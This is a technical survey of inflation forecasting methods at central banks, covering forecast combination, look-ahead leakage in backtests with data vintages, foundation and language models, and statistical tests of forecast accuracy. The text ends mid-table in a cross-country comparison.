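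From 2003 to 2019, SMART was significantly more accurate than an autoregression one and two quarters ahead, but its advantage shrank at longer horizons. Over 2010–2019 it was about as accurate as the bank's own published forecasts. That comparison favours SMART for two reasons. Some of its BVARs and single equations use the bank's published forecasts for other variables as inputs, so they already contain some staff judgement. The designers also chose the details of the weighting partly by trial and error. The tests end in 2019, before the inflation surge.

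In practice, staff adjust SMART's short-term forecast by hand and feed the result into NEMO, the bank's DSGE model. They also use SMART to cross-check NEMO at longer horizons. Robstad's 2025 slides, *A Smarter way to forecast*, show SMART's path for core inflation next to the path that staff proposed instead, so the size of the staff's adjustment is unusually easy to see.

The 2023 version combined only econometric models, so it was not yet a hybrid system. By May 2026, the bank's tools for short-term forecasting included machine learning (Bache, 2026, *Research-based models in monetary policy decision-making*). In a system like SMART, a random forest could be added as a sixteenth ensemble.

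### Fixed Share

SMART's discounting lets the weights drift over several years. The computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published the Fixed Share algorithm in 1998 for cases in which the best forecaster changes. It reduces each forecast's weight according to its latest loss, then takes a small share of all the weight and divides it equally among the forecasts.

In an example update, three forecasts each start with a weight of one-third. The loss is the absolute error in percentage points, the learning rate is 1 and the share is 0.05.

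| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| exp(−1 × loss) | 0.905 | 0.670 | 0.407 |
| Weight after penalty | 0.457 | 0.338 | 0.205 |
| Weight after sharing | 0.450 | 0.338 | 0.212 |

The third row multiplies each starting weight by the number above it and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last row multiplies these weights by 0.95 and adds 0.05/3 to each, which gives new weights of about 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21.

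Sharing has little effect in a single month but a large effect after a forecast has performed poorly for a long time. Suppose forecast C's losses are 0.8 points larger than those of the other two forecasts every month for two years, and then 0.8 points smaller. Without sharing, C's weight would become negligible and take another two years to return to one-third. A share of 0.05 shortens that recovery to four months.

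Chen and colleagues use a version of the rule that allows for the delay before anyone can score a forecast. Every horizon has its own weights. When inflation for month t comes out, the rule scores the forecasts made h months earlier, and it shares before it penalises:

vₜ,ₖ ∝ [(1 − α)vₜ₋₁,ₖ + α/K] × exp(−η × lossₖ)

K is the number of forecasts, the share α is 0.02 and the learning rate η is 0.5. The new forecast is for a month that is still h months away, so the rule then applies the sharing step h more times:

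wₜ,ₖ = (1 − α)ʰvₜ,ₖ + [1 − (1 − α)ʰ]/K

With the losses in the table, the weights for a twelve-month forecast would be 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, noticeably closer to equal.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank could keep its established model and add a new one with zero or small initial weight. Under their settings, with three forecasts, the repeated sharing gives a new model that starts at zero 7% of the weight in the first twelve-month forecast, whatever its record. A bank that wants a trial period in which the new model has no influence on policy has to keep it out of the combination.

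### The regret guarantee

The rule comes with a limit on its regret. This is the combination's total absolute error minus that of the best sequence of single forecasts, picked in hindsight and allowed to switch S times. Over n months, the regret is at most a constant times

ηnh + (1/η) × [(S + 1) log K + S log(1/α) + (n − S − 1) log(1/(1 − α))]

The guarantee requires only that inflation and the forecasts stay within some bounds, which is useful for a series whose behaviour changes from one decade to the next. The limit rises with log K, so adding forecasts weakens the guarantee.

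In a sample of this size, though, the limit is too loose to be reassuring. With 215 months, a twelve-month horizon and four switches, the expression comes to about 1,340, or 6.2 percentage points a month, while the combination's average error after 2020 was 0.41 points. The unstated constant would have to be below one-fifteenth to bring the permitted extra error down to that level. And if every forecast misses a surge, the best sequence in hindsight misses it too, so a combination can also miss it without incurring any regret.

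### Three forecasts of UK inflation

The July 2026 study by Chen and colleagues combines three forecasts of monthly UK headline inflation, at horizons from 1 to 24 months.

The first forecast comes from a seasonal ARIMA model, which predicts inflation from its own past values and past forecast errors, including those from the same month a year earlier. The researchers choose the model's exact form again every month. One candidate form is Atkeson and Ohanian's naive rule, a simple average of inflation over the last twelve months.

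The second uses gradient-boosted trees with the last twelve months of each of 36 monthly series as inputs, including wages, rents, exchange rates, commodity prices and interest rates.

The third applies the same kind of trees to the roughly 90,000 monthly price quotes behind the consumer price index. Individual products come and go too often to serve as predictors, so Chen and colleagues summarise each of eleven spending categories with eleven statistics: the share of prices that did not change, the average of the nonzero changes, and the nine deciles of those changes. Twelve months of these statistics give 1,452 predictors.

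All three models train on the latest ten years of data. For the trees, the researchers fit a separate model at each horizon. They choose whichever of 49 settings had the lowest average error over the last 48 months with known outcomes, so the tuning uses no later information.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the forecast errors, in percentage points. The models forecast the price change in a single month, so these figures are not comparable with errors for year-on-year inflation.

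| | Combination | Seasonal ARIMA | Trees, macro data | Trees, price quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, 1 month | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.171 | 0.185 |
| 6 months | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.180 |
| 12 months | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.176 |
| 18 months | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| 24 months | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.227 |
| 2020–2024, 1 month | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 |
| 6 months | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 |
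| 12 months | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 |
| 18 months | 0.422 | 0.474 | 0.430 | 0.470 |
| 24 months | 0.427 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 |

Before 2020, the combination's error was on average 1.2% larger than the seasonal ARIMA's. From 2020, it was smaller at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average, with reductions of about 30% at the longest horizons but only 3% at twelve months. The combination was also more accurate than all three of its components at 13 of the 24 horizons, which no method of picking a single model could have achieved.

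Most of this gain came from combining the seasonal ARIMA with the macro trees. After 2020, that combination beat the seasonal ARIMA alone at every horizon, by 13% on average. Adding the price quotes lowered the error by another 2.9%. Before 2020, adding them made no difference on average but raised the error by more than 9% at horizons of 22 to 24 months.

Combining forecasts worked better than giving all the predictors to a single set of boosted trees. When Chen and colleagues tried the latter, the trees performed about 20 percentage points worse than the combination before 2020 and 4 points worse afterwards. The combination is also less affected by a bad component forecast. Using 29 statistics per category instead of 11 made the price-quote forecast 7.3 percentage points less accurate after 2020, but made the combination only 2.8 points less accurate.

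The results look better than a bank could have counted on, because Chen and colleagues chose the forecasts partly using outcomes from the years on which they scored them. They added a forecast to the combination only if a scan test found that it had beaten those already included, at least for a while. They ran this test on errors from 2007 to 2024, then scored the chosen forecasts on 2020–2024. In 2015–2019, both sets of trees had been less accurate than the seasonal ARIMA at every horizon, so a bank applying the test in 2019 might well have rejected both and kept the seasonal ARIMA alone.

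The main text also doesn't compare Fixed Share with a plain average of the three forecasts, which is the most important benchmark because equal weights usually do well. At six months, Fixed Share clearly changed the weights, with the average weight on the price-quote forecast rising from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards. At twelve months, that weight rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, close to the one-third it would have in a plain average.

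### Weights that react too late

None of the three forecasts predicted the rise in UK inflation in 2021–22 at the twelve-month horizon, and no weighting could have fixed that, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The combination's advantage came mainly from 2023, when inflation fell, because the seasonal ARIMA predicted that it would stay high and the price-quote forecast did not.

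Weights based on past errors unavoidably lag at long horizons. Suppose an inflationary shock hits in January and a bank weights its twelve-month forecasts this way. Every error it observes through December comes from a forecast made before the shock. Those errors show which model happened to forecast higher inflation beforehand, which may have little to do with which model forecasts best once the shock is in the data. The bank starts to get evidence on that the following January. If the shock has faded by then, the bank will shift weight towards the model that forecasts best in a crisis just as conditions return to normal.

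The UK results give slight evidence of this. After the price-quote forecast's weight peaked in 2023, inflation calmed, and by the end of the sample the seasonal ARIMA was starting to do better again.

A higher learning rate would not remove the delay, and it would make the weights respond more to noise. Chen and colleagues tried setting the learning rate from recent performance, but this changed the average error by no more than 0.3%. A bank can limit the harm by capping how far any weight can move from equal. The repeated sharing does this automatically, and under the study's settings it keeps every weight for a twelve-month forecast between 0.07 and 0.86.

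### Near-duplicate models

How well equal weights work depends on which models are included. Suppose a bank has one BVAR and one random forest, each with an RMSE of 0.40, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an RMSE of 0.35. If the bank then adds three more forests that are just as accurate but differ from the first only in minor settings, equal weights give the forests 80% of the total weight, and the RMSE of the average rises to 0.37.

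Weights based on accuracy don't solve this, because the copies are all equally accurate. Fixed Share doesn't either, because it penalises the copies by the same amount and keeps returning weight to each of them. The optimal formula would account for the copies through their correlations, but Clemen and Winkler found the estimates unstable when forecasts are highly correlated.

Grouping the forecasts by method is a safer remedy. If the bank averages the four forests first and then averages the result with the BVAR, each method again has half the weight. SMART's ensembles only partly work this way, since a third of them contain univariate models. Its trimming rule keeps only the five most accurate of the 15 ensembles at the final step, so all five could be univariate. A bank that wants to preserve variety should require the final combination to include at least one ensemble of each type.

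## Building a backtest that uses only what was known at the time

Banks use past forecast errors to set the weights in a combination and to calculate the RMSE ratios they use to choose a model. If a model had information that no forecaster had at the time, these errors make it look better in the backtest than it will be in use. This problem is called look-ahead leakage.

### The procedure

Chen and Wang include a forecasting protocol in their review. With data vintages added for a central bank, it has eight steps:

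1. Fix the target: the price index, the growth rate, the horizons, and the release that will count as the outcome.
2. For each forecast date, list which figures were already public.
3. Choose an expanding or a rolling estimation window.
4. Tune all settings on data from before the first test date.
5. Refit the model at the forecast date, including any seasonal adjustment, scaling and factors.
6. Forecast every horizon.
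7. Store the forecast with the data, settings and code that produced it, and record any run that failed.
8. Score it when the chosen release comes out, on the same dates as the benchmark.

Most leaks come from a handful of mistakes, and each has a typical symptom.

| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Revised data in place of vintages | Errors grow when the model reruns on the figures first published |
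| Publication lags ignored | Very good results at the shortest horizon, which staff cannot reproduce on the day because a series is missing |
| Seasonal adjustment on the full sample | Forecasts for old dates change when a new year of data arrives |
| Random cross-validation | The error in validation is far smaller than the error on later months |
| Variables chosen with hindsight | The gain comes from one episode that the variables happen to describe |
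| Training on outcomes not yet known | The error hardly rises with the horizon |

### Vintages and publication dates

Let y(m, v) be the figure for month m in the data published in month v. A forecast made in month t can use y(m, t) but no later version. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero and colleagues score against the data published about six months after the target month, so the error at horizon h is

y(t + h, t + h + 6) − forecast made in month t

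The delay avoids the noisy first release without counting every later revision as a forecast error. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes that forecasters specify which release they are predicting, since the first and revised figures for the same month are different targets. The distinction matters more for the US consumption price index than for euro area consumer prices, which statisticians rarely revise.

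Revisions to the predictors are usually the bigger problem. Carriero and colleagues cite research showing that first estimates of annualized GDP growth are later revised by more than one percentage point on average. A model trained on the final figures can react to a slowdown that did not appear in the data available at the time.

Series are also published with different delays. In the *MACROCAST* test, a forecast made in June uses data up to May. If a series is available only up to April, its April value is used for May too, and series with longer delays are left out. A one-month forecast made in June is for July, two months after the latest data. In the same researchers' earlier paper on foundation models, a one-month forecast is for the month right after the latest data, so its one-month results are comparable to *MACROCAST*'s results for the current month.

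The ECB's forest study follows some of these rules. Lenza and colleagues matched the forest's data cut-off to the date of each rival forecast. For example, to compare it with the ECB's survey of professional forecasters from mid-January 2002, they gave the forest data up to December 2001. They also re-estimated the seasonal patterns at every forecast date. Estimating them once on the full sample would have used data from later years that was not available at the time of the forecast.

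Lenza and colleagues acknowledge that revised data gave the forest an advantage over the survey's respondents as well as over the staff. The study describes one cut-off month for all its series, so the forest may also have used figures that had not yet been published. Euro area industrial production, for example, comes out about six weeks after the month ends, so the December figure was not available in mid-January. The forest's clearest win over the survey, in forecasts of average inflation for the current year, comes from this uneven comparison.

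The choice of variables can also leak later information into the test. The forest's 60 predictors resemble a list from a 2018 paper, but the test starts in 2002. The New York Fed first published its index of supply-chain pressure in January 2022, so a model that uses the index to forecast inflation in 2021 benefits from hindsight even if every value is correctly dated. A bank can't fully avoid this, because its economists know what happened. But it can add each series to the test only once the series exists, as Carriero and colleagues do, and report results for a broad set of variables that nobody picked by hand.

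### Windows and tuning

An expanding window keeps all past data and adds each new month. A rolling window also drops the oldest month, so the model adapts faster when relationships change but loses rare events from its training data. This loss is especially harmful for tree models, because it can lower the highest inflation rate they can forecast. At the start of 2021, a ten-year window of US data contained no year-on-year rate above 4%, whereas a window going back to 1960 contained rates above 14%. The bank should choose between the two windows before the test, because running both and reporting the better one is also tuning with hindsight.

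Machine-learning software often tunes settings by random cross-validation, which holds out randomly chosen observations and trains on the rest. With inflation data, this can reward a model for filling in held-out values from neighboring months instead of forecasting them. Suppose monthly price changes were pure noise, so nobody could forecast the year-on-year rate a year ahead. Adjacent year-on-year rates would still share 11 of their 12 monthly changes. If the months on both sides of a held-out month were in the training data, the average of their two rates would explain 92% of the variance in the held-out rate. A flexible model can exploit this whenever a slow-moving predictor reveals roughly which month it is.

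Ordinary cross-validation is valid for some autoregressions, but *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* points out that this does not justify using later data vintages. It is safer to tune on a series of earlier forecasts. In an example with US data, Chen and Wang first fitted their models to data up to December 2014 and compared settings on forecasts made from then until December 2018. They stopped there so that the outcome of the last twelve-month forecast would be known by December 2019, when the test began.

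Even careful tuning may pick a poor model if the future differs from the validation data. Chen and Wang later tried 192 versions of a transformer, a neural network built on attention. The version they selected had a lower validation loss than their original transformer (0.255 against 0.303) but did worse overall in the 2020–2024 test, where its average RMSE ratio to a no-change forecast was 0.987, against 0.926 for the original. It was better for inflation but much worse for interest rates, and validation loss and the RMSE ratio weigh errors differently. They had also seen the original test results before starting the search, and they acknowledge that the test period was no longer unseen.

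### Direct and iterated forecasts

Direct forecasts, like those of the ECB's forest, need a separate model for each horizon, while iterated forecasts apply a one-month model repeatedly. For an autoregression with one lag, the two are

iterated: πₜ₊ₕ = μ + φʰ(πₜ − μ)

direct: πₜ₊ₕ = aₕ + bₕπₜ

where μ is average inflation. If φ is 0.8 and inflation is one point above average, the iterated forecast for three months ahead is 0.51 points above average. The direct model estimates b₃ from the data and might find 0.6 if inflation is more persistent than the one-month model implies.

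Iterated forecasts use the data more efficiently when the one-month model is right, but any error in it compounds. BVARs usually iterate, while tree models usually forecast directly because iterating would require forecasting all their predictors too.

Direct forecasts are prone to leaking future data when training pairs are selected by the date of their predictors. Suppose a bank makes a twelve-month forecast with data up to December 2020. The last pair it can train on matches predictors from December 2019 with inflation in December 2020. If a script builds all the pairs first and then keeps those with predictors dated up to December 2020, the training data will include inflation up to December 2021. The model would then train on most of the first year of the surge it was supposed to forecast.

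### Pandemic observations

In spring 2020, output and employment moved by many times their normal amounts. Those months can distort a backtest through both the data used to estimate the models and the outcomes used to score them.

When estimating a model, a bank can leave out extreme months such as March 2020, or allow for much larger shocks in them so that they get little weight. Linear models and neural networks need this more than trees do, because a tree uses only which side of a threshold a value is on. In a backtest, the treatment also has to be one that staff could have applied at the time. Dropping March 2020 from the data for a forecast made in April 2020 assumes that staff already knew the month was exceptional and how to handle it.

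For scoring, researchers make different choices. Carriero and colleagues end the main test in their foundation-model paper in December 2019, while *MACROCAST* runs to December 2024 but drops outcomes from January to June 2020. Chen and Wang keep every month, and show what happens if they don't:

| Average RMSE ratio to a no-change forecast | 2020–2024 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.795 | 0.821 |
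| Original transformer | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| Transformer chosen from 192 versions | 0.987 | 1.052 |

These averages cover inflation, industrial production growth and the policy rate at four horizons. When the 2020 outcomes are excluded, the last model goes from slightly better than the no-change forecast to clearly worse.

The months of 2020 can also distort comparisons across horizons. In Chen and Wang's test, the lasso's RMSE for production growth is 31.6 points at three months and 11.2 at twelve. The error is lower at twelve months because those results miss the collapse in production, not because forecasting a year ahead is easier. The first forecast date is December 2019, so the twelve-month results include no outcome before December 2020.

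A sensible rule is to report inflation results with and without the first half of 2020, and to keep 2021 and 2022 in both. Policymakers needed to understand the causes of the inflation surge in those two years as it happened, and they would learn little about the risk they care about most from a test that left it out.

### Pretrained models and the equal-hindsight experiment

The procedure above limits the data a bank uses to fit a model, but a pretrained model was fitted before the bank received it. A time-series foundation model released in 2025 may have been trained on US inflation for 2021, and giving it only data up to 2020 does not remove what it learned. Carriero and colleagues report that the listed training data for three of the models they considered include a large part of the test series. Because the training data are undated, it is hard to retrain such a model using only the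 data available in an earlier year.

A clean solution is to score only outcomes from after the model's release. But a model released a year ago can be scored on at most about twelve monthly outcomes, and on only one non-overlapping twelve-month forecast.

Carriero and colleagues gave the econometric models hindsight too, by re-estimating their BVAR and factor model on all data up to December 2022 and then scoring the forecasts for 1985 to 2019 again. When estimated only on earlier data, the two models had been about as accurate as the best foundation models. With hindsight, they beat the autoregression for most series and horizons and clearly beat Moirai and TimesFM.

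The experiment shows that hindsight can improve forecast accuracy by more than the difference between the two kinds of model, so the original comparison can't establish that foundation models forecast as well as a BVAR. It doesn't show how much the foundation models gained from leakage, because the two kinds of model didn't have equal hindsight. The BVAR's coefficients were fitted directly to the 120 series under test, which made up only a tiny part of a foundation model's huge training set.

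Some of the BVAR's improvement is also in-sample fit. In a regression with 75 coefficients and 300 months, for example, adding the test months to the estimation sample lowers the RMSE on those months by 23% without improving the model. The same caution applies to the residual-correction hybrid, because any leakage in its foundation model carries over to it.

### MACROCAST

*MACROCAST*, from June 2026, avoids the problem by building a foundation model that never trains on later data. Carriero and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak. Temporal contamination occurs when the training data include the outcomes the model has to forecast, and revision bias occurs when the training data include revised figures instead of those available at the time.

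The model is a recurrent neural network with about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. It reads a series month by month and keeps a summary H of what it has read:

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ

Here xₜ is the latest data. The matrices A and B depend on xₜ, so the network can retain more of the past in some months than in others. It then turns the summary into forecasts.

In the first of two training stages, the network learns from about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps, spikes and changes of regime. This stage runs only once and takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor. It uses no real data, so it cannot leak future information into the backtest.

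Carriero and colleagues repeat the second stage at every forecast date. They estimate factor models, BVARs and autoregressions on that month's data vintage, use these models to simulate artificial economies, and create others by splicing together blocks of the real vintage. The network trains on slices of the resulting 2,100 panels, each 400 months long. Training takes nine minutes, and the whole update takes less than 45. This is one way to combine the two kinds of model, since the econometric models generate some of the data the network learns from.

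The test covers 123 US series from August 1999 to December 2024. The table gives the median ratio of forecast RMSE to the RMSE of an autoregression with one lag.

| | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
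| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST, a small model with no access to future data, matches Chronos-2, which may have had some access. Its gains over the autoregression are small but widespread. It beats the autoregression for 86% of the series at one month ahead and about 75% at twelve, while the BVAR does so for 53% at one month and 17% at twelve.

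The results for prices are less encouraging. Across 18 price series, MACROCAST's median ratio is 0.962 at one month, slightly worse than Chronos-2's 0.953. From three months on it is about 0.998, the best of the five models but almost no improvement. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's lead at one month could partly reflect its broader training data. But the factor model also did slightly better than MACROCAST at that horizon, so leakage isn't needed to explain the lead.

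In the earlier paper, Moirai and Chronos reduced forecast errors for prices by 5% to 7% at horizons of three to twelve months. Their successors show no such gain in the later paper, with median error ratios within about 1% of the benchmark. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also cover different periods and transform the price indices differently. The later paper's results for individual series include employment and the policy rate but no price index, so a bank would have to run its own test for consumer price inflation.

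MACROCAST also uses some hindsight. Its list of excluded series and its transformations come from work based on the full sample, as the paper acknowledges. Its types of artificial series were chosen in 2026, with the knowledge that economies go through sudden breaks. Every backtest has some hindsight of this kind, and it is a far milder problem than training a model on the outcomes it is supposed to forecast.

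### Language models prompted for forecasts

The look-ahead problem is worse with language models, because their training data include articles explaining what happened to inflation and why. In an early test from 2024, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed prompted a language model for inflation forecasts as of past dates. According to Carriero and colleagues, its errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters at most horizons. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici raised the look-ahead problem themselves and, like many later researchers, told the model not to use information from after the forecast date.

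Later work suggests that this instruction is not enough to limit a model to what was known at the time. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested how well language models remember US economic data. The models recalled some recent statistics precisely but mixed first releases with later revisions. For any given date, a model was also likely to treat some unreleased figures as available.

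In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check whether a language model can ignore what it learned about later years when told to. One of their prompts sets the date as 15 May 2005, gives the latest US growth, inflation and interest rate, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. It then asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. Kimi-K2 based its forecast on the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s and answered 5%, which was exactly right. One correct answer could be luck or good economics, so Eliseev and Seleznev repeat the question many times, then change only the date to one long after the model's release. If the model ignores what it learned about later years, the two sets of forecasts should have the same distribution.

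A second version moves the knowledge cut-off up to the original forecast date to test for context bias, which arises because a model has detailed background knowledge about past dates that it will lack about future ones. None of the language models passed either test. A failure doesn't show how much the backtest overstates accuracy, and a model might have legitimate reasons to answer differently for a distant date. But the test takes little effort to run, and a bank should not rely on a prompted backtest from a model that fails it.

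The most direct evidence comes from *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), which collected US inflation forecasts from ChatGPT in real time. These live forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale, even though prompted backtests had produced forecasts comparable to existing benchmarks. Models released since the paper appeared in February 2026 may do better, but only another live test could show that.

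Researchers have tried other remedies:

- **Asking for recall.** *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company's name and a date, and asks which way the share price moved. A confident answer suggests that the model memorised the outcome. A bank could ask about inflation in the same way.
- **Comparing personas.** *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) assigns the model different personas and studies the gap between their forecasts. It assumes that leakage shifts every forecast by the same amount and so cancels out. If leakage instead pulls each forecast halfway towards the true outcome, it also halves the gap. In either case, a bank needs the forecast itself.
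- **Training on dated text.** He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, train each model only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does the same, retraining from scratch for each date on about 100 billion tokens. To verify the cut-off, it checks that the model becomes steadily worse at predicting text written after it.

Of these methods, only training on dated text removes the leak. But Eliseev and Seleznev point out that models trained this way are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading language models. Their accuracy is best read, as He and colleagues read it, as a lower bound on how well language models can forecast.

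### A checklist for reading someone else's backtest

1. Which release counts as the outcome, and is it the same for every model?
2. Do the predictors come from data vintages? "Pseudo" or "quasi" real time usually means revised data.
3. What was the latest month available for each series, and does the horizon start there or at the forecast date?
4. How many models, variables and settings did the researchers try, and had they already seen the test results?
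5. For a direct forecast h months ahead, do the training predictors stop at least h months before the latest inflation figure?
6. Did the seasonal adjustment, scaling and factors use only data from before each forecast date?
7. Did the developers of any pretrained model release it before the first outcome in the test? If not, treat its accuracy as an upper limit.
8. Did the staff or survey forecasts in the comparison use older data than the model did?
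9. Does the ranking change without the first half of 2020, and how much of the gain comes from 2021 and 2022?
10. Are the individual forecasts available, so that someone else can score them again?

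## Measuring the gain in point accuracy

A sound backtest gives a bank two lists of forecast errors, one for the new model and one for the benchmark. Their RMSEs will almost always differ a little, even if the models are equally accurate. The bank therefore has to work out how easily chance could have produced the difference.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It starts from the difference between the two squared errors at each date:

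dₜ = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

The test statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ω² is the long-run variance of d, which is its ordinary variance γ₀ plus twice its autocovariances:

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

If the two models are equally accurate and the sample is long, DM falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

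Suppose a bank has 80 quarterly forecasts, the benchmark's mean squared error is 0.50, the model's is 0.45, and ω² is 0.09. Then

DM = 0.05 / √(0.09/80) = 1.49

The RMSE has fallen from 0.71 to 0.67, a ratio of 0.95. This 5% improvement over twenty years is not statistically significant at the usual level. If the errors kept behaving in the same way, the bank would need about 138 quarters of forecasts, or 35 years, for the test statistic to reach the critical value of 1.96.

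The autocovariances matter because year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so one surge in inflation affects several errors in a row. In the example, γ₀ might be 0.04 and the next three autocovariances 0.013, 0.008 and 0.004. An analyst who left out those three would get a statistic of 2.24 and report a significant gain.

In small samples the test finds differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

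√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For year-ahead forecasts (h = 4 quarters), the correction lowers the statistic in the example from 1.49 to 1.43. With only 16 forecasts, it would cut the statistic by 22% and raise the critical value to 2.13.

### Nested models and many models

A model nests the benchmark if it contains the benchmark as a special case. For example, an autoregression with a hundred extra indicators nests the plain autoregression. If the indicators are useless, the larger model should forecast worse, because estimating their coefficients adds noise. The ordinary test therefore tends to miss indicators that contain some information.

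Todd Clark and Kenneth West's 2007 correction adds the average squared gap between the two forecasts to d̄. If both models have a mean squared error of 0.50 and the average squared gap is 0.04, the corrected difference is 0.04 in favour of the larger model, although its forecasts were no more accurate. The correction helps to test whether an indicator is informative, but a bank choosing between forecasts should look at the uncorrected difference.

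Testing many models raises the chance of a false positive. If a bank compares 20 independent models with a benchmark, and all are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly more accurate in a one-sided 5% test.

The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, deals with this by testing the models together. It first tests whether all of them are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. At the 10% level, the surviving set contains the best model with a probability of at least 90% in large samples. When the data are uninformative, the set stays large, and the bank has no good statistical reason to prefer one survivor to another.

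### Gains confined to part of the sample

An average over the whole sample can hide a temporary gain. Suppose a new model's absolute error is 0.3 points smaller than the benchmark's for six months, then 0.1 points larger for eighteen. The average difference over the two years is zero, so a full-sample test shows no gain, even if those six months mattered most for policy.

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published two tests in 2010 for comparing forecasting models whose relative accuracy may change over time. The fluctuation test compares the models over a rolling window of fixed length and uses the most extreme result. The one-time reversal test checks for a single date after which the ranking changed. Both tests cover one forecast horizon at a time.

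The scan test by Chen and colleagues searches over the starting month, the length of the period and the horizon together. Its null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as accurate as the new model in every month and at every horizon. For a period of ℓ months, the statistic is

T = S / (ℓ^0.4 × Q^0.1)

S is the sum of the monthly differences between the benchmark's absolute error and the model's. Q is the sum of squared deviations of those differences from their average in the period. Dividing S by Q to the power 0.5 would fully standardise it, but in a period as short as six months the differences can vary very little by chance, which would make T misleadingly large. In the researchers' simulations, a power of 0.1 avoided false positives most reliably.

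The scan statistic is the largest T. With 215 months of UK data, periods of 6 to 12 months and 24 horizons, there are 34,776 values of T, so the largest will look impressive even if the new model has no advantage. To allow for this, the researchers multiply the deviations by random numbers, find the largest T again, and repeat this 4,999 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these artificial maximums that exceed the real one.

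They used the test to decide which forecasts of UK inflation to combine. The table gives the p-values for an advantage at some horizon, either in a period of 6 to 12 months or over the whole sample.

| | Some period of 6–12 months | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with macro data against seasonal ARIMA | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Trees with price quotes against seasonal ARIMA | 0.041 | 0.152 |
| Trees with price quotes against trees with macro data | 0.258 | 0.026 |

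The scan test was designed for cases like the second row, where the price-quote forecast beat the seasonal ARIMA only from 2020 onwards. The scan detected this advantage, but the full-sample test did not.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Chen and colleagues accepted a forecast if either of its two p-values was below 0.05, which can raise the false-positive rate to nearly 10%. Requiring a p-value below 0.025 would bring the rate back to 5%. The macro forecast would still narrowly pass, but the price-quote forecast would fail against both rivals. In addition, a significant scan shows only that a model was better at some time in the past, so a bank still has to decide whether those conditions are likely to return.

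### Random forests in the United States

Much of the interest in using machine learning to forecast inflation goes back to *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* by Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019; published in a journal in 2021). They found that models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than the usual benchmarks for US inflation, and that the random forest "dominates all other models". They attributed the forest's accuracy to how it selects variables and to possible non-linear links between inflation and past economic data.

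The forest's lead over linear methods was less decisive than that wording suggests. In *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods*, Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter (2025) quote the US study's model-confidence-set p-values, which averaged 0.95 across horizons for the forest and 0.77 for ridge regression, a linear method. A model is excluded from the set only when its p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.10, and ridge's average was far above that.

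In *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024) replicated the main US results, added more methods, and tested them on Canadian and UK data. The random forest kept its advantage in the UK, but the advantage was smaller in Canada, where, as Montes-Galdón notes, gradient-boosted trees were more accurate. When Naghi and colleagues extended the US sample to October 2022, the forest forecast poorly from 2020 onwards, when central banks most needed good forecasts.

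### Results from other countries

Berben and colleagues at the Dutch central bank ran one of the most thorough comparisons, using 61 models and 129 monthly series. Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025), in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, compared linear models, trees and neural networks using a few predictors chosen from theory. Oancea, Simionescu and Pospisil (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Techniques Outperform Autoregressive Distributed Lag Models in Inflation Forecasting?*, studied Romania and then nine central and eastern European countries. Badrawani (2025), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data*, used data on card payments and bank transfers in Indonesia. The table also includes a 2026 comparison of ten models for Croatia.

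| | Test period | Horizons | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2010–2023 | 1–12 months | Random walk with drift | RMSE ratios as low as 0.52; ridge best overall |
| Netherlands | 2010–2023 | 1–10 months | Central bank's official forecast | Few gains, nearly all for industrial goods |
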